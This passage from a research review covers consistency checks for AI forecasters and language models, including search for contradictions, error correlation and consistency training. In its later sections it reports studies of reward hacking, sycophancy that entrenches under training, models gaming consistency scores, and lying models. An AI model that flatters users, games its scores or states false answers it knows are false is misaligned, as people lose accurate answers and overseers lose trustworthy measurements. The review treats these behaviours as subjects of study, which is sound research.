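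There may also be no right answer when a forecast affects the outcome it predicts. Suppose a dam has an 80% chance of collapsing, but engineers will reinforce it, cutting the chance to 10%, if the published forecast is at least 50%. No published forecast can be correct, because a forecast of 50% or more lowers the chance to 10% and a lower one leaves it at 80%.

An evaluator can restore the ordinary rules by fixing what the public sees. For example, the evaluator can ask how likely the bank is to fail if the published forecast is 5%. That question has one correct answer, but it doesn't test which forecast the model would choose to publish, and in this example that choice determines whether there is a run on the bank.

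Fluri and colleagues consider the problem critical for superhuman models that guide important decisions. If operators refuse to follow a model's recommendation because they find it inconsistent, the check has changed what happens next. Their framework collects all the forecasts in parallel and does not account for multiple fixed points.

### Searching for the failures

Random testing is an inefficient way to find rare errors, even with a perfect rule. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find Leela's errors faster. It started with 1,000 random pawnless boards and scored each by how much Leela's evaluation changed when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It then selected high-scoring boards, swapped pieces between pairs of them, and made a small random change to each, such as moving a piece to another square. After up to 20 rounds, it started again with new boards, and it continued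 until it had tested 50,000 boards in total.

The table compares three runs of this search against random sampling. It shows the share of boards on which Leela's evaluations differed by more than each amount. Leela searched 1,600 nodes each time.

| Search | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Genetic, run 1 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
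| Genetic, run 2 | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Genetic, run 3 | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

The genetic algorithm found fewer small gaps but many more large ones. Fluri and colleagues report an improvement of up to nine times, which matches the first run's figure for gaps above 0.75, and the second run did even better. The exact factor is unreliable, since 0.01% of 50,000 boards is only about five. The algorithm may have found fewer small gaps partly because it compared each board with one rotated version, while the main experiment recorded the largest difference across seven rotations and reflections.

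A search of this kind needs only the model's answers, not access to its internals. It also needs a rule that a program can apply millions of times without error, which rotation provides. The same search would be risky with paraphrases, because an algorithm that looks for the biggest difference between two answers will favour rewordings that changed the meaning, and even a perfect forecaster has reason to answer those differently.

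The boards the directed search found are also very unlike those in real games, and Martin and colleagues' main criticism of the Stockfish study was that it relied too heavily on such positions. This criticism matters less if someone might deliberately give a system inputs it handles badly. But the failure rate in a directed search doesn't show how often the system will fail in ordinary use.

Fluri and colleagues' experiment on human-rights law shows how much faster a search can be when the evaluator can look inside the model. The researchers used a small legal language model, trained on the facts of past cases, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. It was right in about 82% of test cases. They then had GPT-3.5-turbo reword one fact in each of 500 cases and checked by hand that the meaning was unchanged. When they picked the fact at random, the prediction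 rarely changed, and only when the original prediction had been close to even.

The model assigns a weight to each fact as it reads a case. When the researchers instead reworded the fact with the largest weight, half of the model's "no violation" predictions flipped to "violation". Only 7% flipped the other way, which suggests a strong bias towards finding violations. The researchers needed access to the model's weights and the ability to judge whether two sentences state the same fact, but they didn't need to know how the court should have ruled or know more law than the model.

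It can be hard to judge whether a rewording matters to a legal case. In one example from Fluri and colleagues, an applicant had inherited shares in "several" plots of land in a village. One rewording changed this to "numerous" plots, and another to "a few" plots in a town. These changes would probably not matter to a court, but others of this size could. The model they tested dates from 2020, and Fluri and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to systems such as GPT-4. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) studies a similar approach in which an explanation of the model's answer guides the change and a separate step checks that the meaning has stayed the same.

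### Checks that models write and vet

People can't write and read many thousands of related questions, so most large tests now use language models to do both. Paleka and colleagues used models to write and vet their question sets. They also had GPT-4o screen over 500 questions from forecasting sites for clarity and precise terms, and only 242 passed. The researchers used their own corrections to questions to improve the screening instructions.

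The vetting model may be weaker than the model under test. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 altered the exam questions, and GPT-5.2 or Claude Haiku 4.5 validated the changes. This is reasonable if the changes are easy to validate, and a modest model can confirm that four answer options have been reordered. It is less safe when a rule's validity depends on a fine distinction.

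Suppose a vetting model treats "deaths" and "casualties" as the same thing and approves the pair of questions about war between the United States and China. A forecaster that makes the same mistake gives both questions the same probability and passes. A better forecaster distinguishes the two terms, gives the second question a higher probability and fails. The check then penalises the stronger system for avoiding the vetting model's mistake, and an evaluator who read only the scores would wrongly conclude that the weaker forecaster was better.

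Mancoridis and Hitzig partly avoid the need for someone else to vouch for the test questions by having the same model write and answer them. In one of their tests, a model is asked to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that all the original options become wrong, add "none of the above", and then answer the new question. If it picks one of the original options, it has made a mistake in either the rewrite or the answer. But the test can't distinguish a model that doesn't know the subject from one that is bad at writing exam questions, and a model that makes the same mistake at both stages passes.

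### Common-sense checks

A model can also judge whether forecasts make sense together when no exact rule applies. FutureSearch's pair of forecasts gives an 8% chance that Russia invades any European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These numbers are consistent with the rules of probability, but Austria can't plausibly account for that much of the risk.

Someone has to decide how much of the risk Austria could account for before that objection can become a rule. One reviewer might allow 2%, which would cap the Austrian forecast at 0.16%, while another might allow 10%, which would cap it at 0.8%. The agent's forecast of 7% exceeds both limits, but a forecast of 0.5% would exceed only the first, so whether it failed the check would depend on the reviewer.

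FutureSearch has a language model review related forecasts in groups, in date order so that it can't use information from later questions. The reviewer revises forecasts that are inconsistent with each other, and FutureSearch measures the inconsistency by the size of the revisions. In eight cases, the reviewer recorded a different number from the one it had reached in its written reasoning, nearly always just that number's first digit. FutureSearch could correct these errors because the reasoning stated the intended value. If the reviewer had misjudged the politics instead, its reasoning and its recorded number would have matched, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

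In an online summary of their work, Fluri and colleagues suggested that future checks could draw on background knowledge and return an "implausibility score" instead of a verdict. Such a score could cover far more questions than strict logic does, including many on which a strong model never violates the laws of probability. But it would lose the guarantee that made the method attractive, which is that a violation proves an error. If a reviewing model rates a forecast as implausible, the evaluator learns only that two models disagree, and needs another reason to trust the reviewing model over a system that may have better information.

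## Whether the errors of stronger models still show up as contradictions

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be less likely to produce contradictions. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, and consistency checks expose 150 of the errors. A better model gets 60 wrong, and the checks expose ten. The checks miss 50 errors in both cases, which is a quarter of the first model's errors and five sixths of the second's.

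Two studies measured how this mix changes as models grow, and at first sight they point in opposite directions.

### Errors that repeat

*Too Consistent to Detect* compared nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models, ranging in size from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). The models answered short questions about trivia and science. The researchers counted both self-consistent errors, which a model repeats in every sample, and inconsistent errors, which vary between samples.

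Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeating the question therefore exposed a smaller share of the larger models' errors. The self-consistent errors may not have been the same ones across model sizes. A larger model may have corrected some of the smaller model's repeated errors but consistently given a wrong answer to other questions where the smaller model's answers had varied.

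The researchers also tested several ways of detecting errors, including semantic entropy, which asks a question several times, groups the answers by meaning and treats a wide spread as a sign of error. They scored each method by the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and both question sets, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

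Much of this collapse follows from the definition of a self-consistent error. The model repeats such errors, so a method that looks for variation finds almost none. Some correct answers do vary, and the method rates those as more suspicious than the repeated errors, so its score can fall below chance.

Another method, asking a model whether its own answer was true, scored between 0.53 and 0.75 on self-consistent errors. The best method was a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise errors from the model's internal activations. When the researchers trained and tested it on the same set of questions, it scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on self-consistent errors and between 0.86 and 0.96 on inconsistent ones. The activations therefore still contained some information about self-consistent errors, but training the probe required questions with known answers.

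### Errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the truth, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a model forecasts an event many times, giving it a probability of 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half, and the event happens. The average forecast is 0.7, which is 0.3 below the outcome of 1, so the squared bias is 0.09. Each forecast is 0.2 from the average, so the variance is 0.04. These add up to 0.13, which is the average of the two Brier scores, 0.25 and 0.01. Variance therefore accounts for 31% of the error. A model that said 0.7 every time would have an error of 0.09, all of it from bias.

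Hägele and colleagues studied the share of error that comes from variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, and usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. Their main results calculate this share with a formula based on logarithms, but they found similar patterns with Brier scores.

The variance share rose when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models tend to reason for longer about harder questions, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had a much larger variance share but about the same accuracy.

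Model size had mixed effects on the share of error that came from variance. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and grouped the questions by how long the largest model took to reason about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their share of error from variance fell on the easiest questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the minimum of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance.

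A rising variance share can be a sign of progress. Suppose a model picks one of two options and is right with probability p. Its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its variance share is p. If a small model is right 20% of the time and a larger one is right 80% of the time, the variance share rises from 20% to 80%. This may explain some of the trend on hard questions, since the larger Qwen3 models improved fastest on them.

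### How the two findings fit together

The studies agree on easy questions. If inconsistent errors become rarer and self-consistent errors don't, variation accounts for a smaller share of the total error, as Hägele and colleagues found. The studies appear to conflict on hard questions that need long reasoning. A trivia question usually depends on one fact, which the model may have learned wrongly, while a long calculation has many steps where the model can make a mistake.

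The measures also differ on mixed cases. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 14 times out of 15 and the right answer once. *Too Consistent to Detect* would count this as an inconsistent error, but variance accounts for only a fifteenth of the error.

Ding's data suggest that a model's errors don't vary just because the questions are hard. On graduate-level science questions, without instructions to reason step by step, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, compared with 62% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. But its most common answer was right slightly less often, 48% compared with 52%.

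In a separate comparison, step-by-step reasoning made agreement a better sign of correctness. GPT-4.1-mini reached 80% agreement equally often with and without reasoning, but reasoning cut the error rate among those answers from 39% to 28%. The trends in these studies may not extend to the best models of late 2026, which are stronger than all the models tested.

Averaging several answers also reduces the share of error that comes from variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. In the example above, averaging four independent forecasts would cut the variance from 0.04 to 0.01 and its share of the error from 31% to 10%. The forecasts would be more accurate, but repeating the question would reveal a smaller share of the remaining error.

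### Stable answers that contradict each other

Both studies measured how much a model's answers to the same question vary. Hägele and colleagues changed the worked examples before each exam question, but not the question itself. Neither study tested whether answers to different questions were consistent with each other.

A model with no variance can still contradict itself. Suppose it always gives an event a 70% chance and its negation 50%. The two forecasts add up to 120%, and the arbitrage profit is about 0.043, more than four times the threshold that Paleka and colleagues use.

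Whether a bias shows up as a contradiction depends on the biases in related answers. Suppose the ideal forecast for the event is 60%. The model's 70% is then ten points too high, and so is its 50% for the negation, which should be 40%. Together, these errors produce the 20-point violation. If the model said 70% and 30%, one forecast would be ten points too high and the other ten points too low, and the check would pass. In general,

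Pr(A) + Pr(not A) − 1 = b₁ + b₂ + noise

where b₁ and b₂ are the average errors in the two forecasts, and the noise is the random variation in the answers. A stronger model may have very little noise and still fail the check badly if b₁ and b₂ don't cancel. Measuring sampling agreement at different model sizes reveals how the noise changes, but not whether the biases become better matched.

Tests that compare answers to different questions suggest that stable contradictions can persist in stronger models. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers 95% of the time in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment but still contradicted itself across questions. In Fluri and colleagues' forecasting tests, GPT-4's gains in consistency did not extend to Bayes' rule.

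### More search in chess

Chess provides a more direct test, because Fluri and colleagues could make Leela stronger by letting it search more positions, without changing its neural network or the rules. Its evaluations were nearly deterministic, so almost any contradiction would recur if they tested the same position again.

The table shows how often Leela's evaluation changed by more than each amount after its own recommended move.

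| Search nodes | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 800 | 12.8% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, cut the number of gaps above 0.05 by a factor of 3 and the number above 0.25 by a factor of about 6.6. The decline roughly follows a power law, with each doubling of the search over this range removing about 31% of the gaps above 0.05 and 47% of those above 0.25. If the pattern continued, another tenfold reduction in gaps above 0.25 would take roughly 40,000 nodes.

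The contradictions therefore became rarer but did not disappear, although the researchers found no gaps above 0.75 at the two highest settings. Rarer failures take more work to find. If 0.03% of positions produce a large gap, an evaluator needs to test about 10,000 positions to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A program can easily test that many in chess, but writing and carefully checking 10,000 sets of forecasting questions would be a large project.

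Consistency depends on more than playing strength. Fluri and colleagues matched two versions of Stockfish to Leela's strength. The version with a neural network changed its evaluation by more than 0.5 after 1.1% of recommended moves. The version with handwritten formulas, which searched about 50 times as many positions, did so after 0.2%.

When both versions searched the same number of positions, the handwritten one was much weaker, but its figure of 1.2% was almost the same as the neural network's. It did much worse on rotated boards, however. The researchers see this as slight evidence that more search improves consistency more than a better evaluation function. They also point out that a weak engine can "fail consistently", so an evaluator can't infer strength from consistency alone.

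### Adding a second model

When a model makes the same mistake in all its related answers, comparing them with a second model's answers may still reveal a contradiction. This consistency check can't expose an error that both models make.

*Too Consistent to Detect* found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The researchers used such differences to improve their probe by having a second model read the first model's answer, training another probe on the second model's activations, and combining the two probes' outputs. Scores on self-consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

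Some of that gain may come from using a more capable model rather than a different one. When Qwen2.5-72B read answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination did not use the smaller model's activations.

Zhang and colleagues found that two models' errors overlapped much more than chance would produce. In their finance tests, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both gave consistent wrong answers in 159 of 4,264 cases, 3.5 times the roughly 45 they expected by chance. But the figure of 45 seems to cover all shared errors, consistent or not. They found 282 of those, so the like-for-like ratio would be 6.3. Many of these cases are versions of the same question, so the number of separate shared mistakes is smaller.

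The two results can both be right, because an overlap of 9.6% may also be well above chance. For example, if Llama made self-consistent errors on 5% of all questions, unrelated errors would overlap on at most about 5% of the questions that Qwen got wrong. The overlap also depends on the type of question. The trivia and science questions were open-ended, and *Too Consistent to Detect* counted an overlap only if both models gave the same wrong answer. Most of the finance questions offered a short list of options, so the models had fewer ways to differ.

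Larger comparisons suggest that shared errors are common, especially among accurate models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

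More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On the smaller leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for having the same developer.

The questions themselves may explain part of this pattern. Accurate models get the easy questions right, so more of their remaining errors may come from questions with one very tempting wrong option. Some of their "errors" may also be right answers that a mistaken answer key marks wrong. The link between model strength and shared errors was less clear in Ding's exploratory comparison, where GPT and Claude models shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict, but only for the two smaller of the three Claude models.

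Choosing a model from another family doesn't help much. Gorbett and colleagues used probes to judge whether claims were true, and found that errors had a correlation of 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family. But both probes in a pair accepted the same false claim almost as often across families (8.9% of the time) as within them (9.8%). With a second type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

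Their formula for how often both accept a false claim explains why the effect is so small:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If both error rates are 20%, independent errors would coincide on 4% of false claims. This overlap rises to 9.8% if the correlation is 0.36 and to 8.2% if it is 0.26. Lowering both error rates to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.36 would reduce the overlap to 6.8%. In this example, a modest gain in accuracy reduces the overlap more than switching to another model family does.

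Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all the models in a large group fail on the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations.

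Suppose, for example, that three models each get half of the questions wrong, and each pair fails together on a quarter of them, as it would if errors were independent. All three models might fail together on a quarter of the questions, or they might never all fail on the same question. The figures for pairs are the same in both cases.

Chen's estimate is based on only 17 problems, and any problem with a wrong answer key would be among them. Models that all fail a problem may also give different wrong answers, and comparing those answers would still expose an error.

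In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so in about 90% of the cases where the majority vote was wrong, some model had given the right answer. An evaluator who compared the answers would have seen the disagreement but needed another way to find out which model was right.

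## Whether consistency keeps its meaning once a model is optimised for it

Paleka and colleagues found that the more consistent of the forecasting models they tested tended to be more accurate. One likely reason is that both consistency and forecasting depend on general ability, including careful interpretation of questions and broad knowledge of the world. Training a model specifically for consistency might improve only its consistency score, which would then be a poor indicator of accuracy. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

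A contradiction would still prove an error, however the developer trained the model. But if the developer trained it to be consistent, a good consistency score might no longer indicate a good forecaster.

### Prompting for one rule

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tried to make GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 more consistent by prompting, which takes less compute than training. They told the models to begin each answer by writing out the opposite question, then to answer both questions together. A model that does this works through the same pair of questions whichever one the evaluator asks, so its answers to the two should add up to about 100%. In a second version, they told the models to rewrite each question in a standard wording and answer that instead, which should make their answers to paraphrases more consistent.

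The table shows the share of question sets with strong violations.

| Model and instructions | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, opposite question first | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, standard wording first | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, opposite question first | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
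| GPT-3.5-turbo, standard wording first | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |

Writing out the opposite question cut GPT-4's strong negation violations from 19 to 5 of 175 sets. An evaluator who tested only negation would have seen a large improvement and missed that paraphrase violations rose from 13 to 18 of 104 sets and Bayes' rule violations from 30 to 35 of 51. These increases could easily be chance, and Fluri and colleagues call the result only a small bit of evidence that improving one kind of consistency doesn't improve the rest. Putting questions into a standard wording didn't even help with paraphrases, partly because the models didn't arrive at the same wording each time.

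### Repairing forecasts by logic alone

Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster that corrects a model's forecasts after the model has made them. It works in four steps:

1. Generate one or more questions related to the original by a rule, such as its opposite.
2. Ask the model all the questions separately.
3. Find the consistent set of probabilities that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers.
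4. Return the corrected probability for the original question.

The third step needs no new method, because the calculation of the arbitrage profit already produces these probabilities.

A forecaster repaired in this way can still break the rule. Suppose the model answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it, and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. For paraphrases, the program averages the log odds of the answers, so it combines 0.5 and 0.6 and returns about 0.55 for the original question. If someone then asks the first rewording, the program rewords that question, combines 0.6 and 0.7, and returns about 0.65, so the two repaired answers are still ten percentage points apart.

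Applying the program to its own output can narrow the gap, because each round draws on more wordings. Negation is easier to repair because negating a question twice gives roughly the original, so the program works with nearly the same pair each time.

Repeated repair quickly becomes expensive. One round with all ten rules takes 49 calls to a language model per question, and four nested rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model. Paleka and colleagues therefore tested only three rules: negation, paraphrase and ExpEvidence, which links the forecast for A to the forecasts for A with and without another event B. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's average arbitrage profit on news questions before repair and after four rounds, where lower is better.

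| | No repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | ExpEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Cond | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
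| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Each repair reduced violations of its own rule, but the negation repair doubled the violations of the conditional-probability rule and made the forecasts less accurate. Fixing one rule can break another. Suppose a model gives A 50%, B given A 80%, and "A and B" 40%, which is consistent because 50% × 80% = 40%. It also gives the opposite of "A and B" 40%, when the two should add up to 100%. The negation repair averages the 40% for "A and B" with the 60% implied by its opposite, which raises "A and B" to 50% and violates the conditional-probability rule.

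Paleka and colleagues conclude that the gains don't carry over reliably to other checks or to accuracy. With ExpEvidence, however, violations of all ten rules fell and the Brier score improved. The researchers had expected this repair to help more widely because it makes the model consider other relevant events. If that is why it helped, the improvement came from extra information as well as logic.

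### Why a logical repair can reduce accuracy

In theory, making a set of forecasts coherent should never make it less accurate. Dragonevskiy proves a version of a known theorem that moving to the nearest coherent forecasts improves the set's total Brier score whatever happens. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.9 and its opposite 0.4. The nearest coherent forecasts are 0.75 and 0.25. The total squared error falls from 0.17 to 0.125 if the event happens and from 1.17 to 1.125 if it doesn't, an improvement of 0.045 either way. ArbitrageForecaster has the same kind of guarantee for logarithmic scores, where the improvement equals the trader's profit.

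But the guarantee applies to the total error on both questions, and ArbitrageForecaster returns only the answer to the first. If the event happens, the squared error on that answer rises from 0.01 to 0.0625, and the total falls only because the answer to the opposite question was so bad. If a model is generally worse at negated questions, a repair that weights both answers equally will make many good forecasts worse. This may have happened to GPT-4o-mini, though the experiment didn't test it.

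Dragonevskiy also applied a purely logical repair to a small language model's answers about real facts. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points on pairs linked by negation and fell by about three points on pairs that asked the same thing in different ways. The model was close to guessing on the second group, and making its guesses agree added no knowledge.

### Training on outcomes instead

Developers can make a model more consistent without aiming at consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The training rewarded correct answers and well-judged probabilities, but never compared the model's answers across related questions. They tested the trained model, OpenForecaster-8B, with Paleka and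 colleagues' ten checks on events up to 2028.

The average arbitrage profit fell by 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026, and the average frequentist score fell by 4%. (The main text gives 44% and 19%, but the paper's results for the individual checks support the lower figures.) By the arbitrage measure, the model improved on nine of the ten rules, by as much as 67% for Consequence and 75% for And, but by only 3% for CondCond. It got 46% worse on negation. The average profit for the other nine rules fell by a quarter.

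Chandak and colleagues don't explain the negation result. It would have badly misled an evaluator who used no other check, because the training also made the model more accurate on both open-ended and Metaculus questions. With GPT-4's prompt, the same check would have misled the evaluator in the other direction.

The overall fall in the score is modest and comes from one trained model, but it is better evidence of real improvement than ArbitrageForecaster's fall on negation. Nobody had optimised the model for the checks, so its lower score was unlikely to come from gaming them.

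### A repair that uses common sense

FutureSearch also corrects forecasts after an agent has made them, but its reviewing model can use what it knows about the world. On 1,430 questions, the corrections improved the Brier scores of all nine agents tested, four of them significantly. The largest gain was 0.0031, for an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5, and the smallest was 0.0003, for one built on Claude Opus 5. These gains are small, but the largest is about equal to the gap between second and fourth place in FutureSearch's ranking.

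Common sense has an advantage over a logical repair because it also applies to forecasts that break no rule, such as an 8% chance that Russia invades another European country and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. ArbitrageForecaster would change neither number, while FutureSearch suggests raising the first a little and lowering the second a lot.

Common sense can also help decide which answer to change. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 for an event and 0.4 for its opposite, a purely logical repair changes both. A reviewer with good reason to think the event nearly certain would keep the 0.9 and cut the 0.4 to 0.1.

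The reviewer is in effect a second forecaster, though, so some of the gain may come from a second opinion rather than from consistency. Having the same reviewer revise each forecast without seeing the related ones could test this, but FutureSearch reports no such comparison. It found that the less consistent agents gained more, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. That fits both explanations, because those agents were also generally less accurate, which left more for a second opinion to correct.

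The repair also makes FutureSearch's measure of consistency less useful. That measure is the size of the reviewer's revisions, and the reviewer should find little to change in forecasts it has already revised. The repaired agents would therefore look about equally consistent even if some were still much more accurate than others.

### Penalising contradictions in training

Prompts and repairs leave the model itself unchanged. Several researchers proposed in 2026 to remove contradictions in training instead. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that current methods score each answer separately and therefore miss faults that appear only when someone compares answers. They would train a model to maximise

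score on individual answers + λ × consistency across related answers

where λ sets how much consistency counts. Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book as a penalty. It needs no outcomes, so developers could apply it to any number of questions about 2035.

Dragonevskiy gives another reason to think ordinary training isn't enough. Language models first learn by imitating text, and people who disagree often write differently. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, and that 70% of those who assert it write formally, compared with 30% of those who deny it. A perfect imitator will give the claim a 70% chance when asked formally and 30% when asked informally. The model is reproducing the data correctly, so removing the contradiction requires training that compares the two answers, not more data.

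Dragonevskiy tested such a penalty on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. Every run trained the model to answer factual questions correctly. Some runs also penalised it for the profit a trader could make from its answers to a statement and its negation, or to the same question in two formats. On new statements, the typical profit from a statement and its negation was 0.003 with the penalty and 0.331 without it.

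But in two of the four penalised runs, the models did no better than chance on simple chains of reasoning. These models either answered 50% to everything or gave confident answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth. Pres and colleagues expect trivial solutions of this kind, which is why their formula includes a score for individual answers. This experiment also scored individual answers, but on a separate set of questions rather than on the pairs in the consistency test.

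In the next experiment, Dragonevskiy also penalised wrong answers within the pairs wherever the truth was known. Eight of ten runs then met the standard for stability. The typical profit from negation fell to 0.0015, compared with 0.282 without the penalties, and accuracy on facts was about the same (85% and 83%). The added penalties may not explain all of the improvement, because Dragonevskiy also began saving the best version of the model from each run. With the same settings, one of four runs on a larger, 7-billion-parameter model still failed.

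These results show that training can remove most contradictions of a chosen kind without reducing accuracy, as long as something ties the answers to the truth. They don't show that consistency training makes a model more knowledgeable.

A consistency score also doesn't determine which of two conflicting answers should change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models so that their stated rules and their behaviour match. If a model says it refuses a certain kind of request but complies with one, the training can succeed by making the model refuse or by relaxing the stated rule. Which of these happens may matter a great deal for safety.

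Training for agreement can strengthen a fault. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately gave 108 models faults and then applied seven methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself across samples, wordings or formats. The methods mostly reduced reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored), but each of the seven made sycophancy worse more often than better. A sycophantic model might confirm a user's claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6.

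Africa and Mani suggest that optimising a model for agreement removes intermittent faults and reinforces stable ones, though in follow-up tests they traced much of the effect to retraining the models on their own output. Most of the methods they tested are closer to sampling agreement or paraphrase checks than to a Dutch-book penalty, so the result may not apply to checks that link different questions.

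### Keeping some checks out of training

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to do well on consistency without becoming more accurate. The simplest safeguard is to test the model on consistency rules not used in training. Such a test would have revealed the problem with ArbitrageForecaster's negation repair, which cut negation violations by almost 90% while the average violation across all ten checks rose by half.

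New wordings can serve the same purpose. Dragonevskiy trained another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, with negations that began "it is not the case that" (in Russian), then tested it with "it is false that". The typical profit was 0.0052 with the new wording, nearly 700 times higher than with the training wording. That was still 24 times lower than in models trained without the penalty, so most of the improvement carried over, but a test using only the training wording would have made the model look almost perfectly consistent.

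An evaluator can run out of probability rules to hold back from training. If a developer penalises the full Dutch-book profit, the training covers all of them at once, and the evaluator can hold back only new questions, wordings and subjects. These also lose their value if the developer keeps testing versions of the model on them and releases the one that scores best.

Another remedy is to vary the checks during training. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing a few at random for each question. This takes less compute than applying all of them, and it makes it harder for a model to succeed with a trick that satisfies only some of the checks, such as answering 50% to everything.

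They also suggest having a second model look for questions on which the first will contradict itself, and Andrews makes a similar proposal. Dragonevskiy tried this with a small network that divided its bets among eight pairs of statements. Four pairs had a real logical link and four only appeared to, and the network wasn't told which were which. The share of its bets on the real pairs rose from about 50% to about 75%. The model trained against this network became roughly as consistent as one trained against a perfect trader, but it did worse on chains of reasoning.

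A forecaster that treats every event as a coin toss and combines the probabilities correctly never contradicts itself, so neither random nor adversarial checks can catch it. Detecting that failure requires questions with known answers. A developer who has enough of them can train on outcomes and save the consistency checks for the test, as Chandak and colleagues did. Forecasts decades ahead have no outcomes to train on, so a consistency penalty is most tempting there, but evaluators also have few other tests for those forecasts.

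## Whether consistency checks can expose dishonest answers

A model can give a false answer by mistake or knowingly. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A contradiction exposes a false answer, but it doesn't show whether the model believed it.

### Why contradictions might reveal lies

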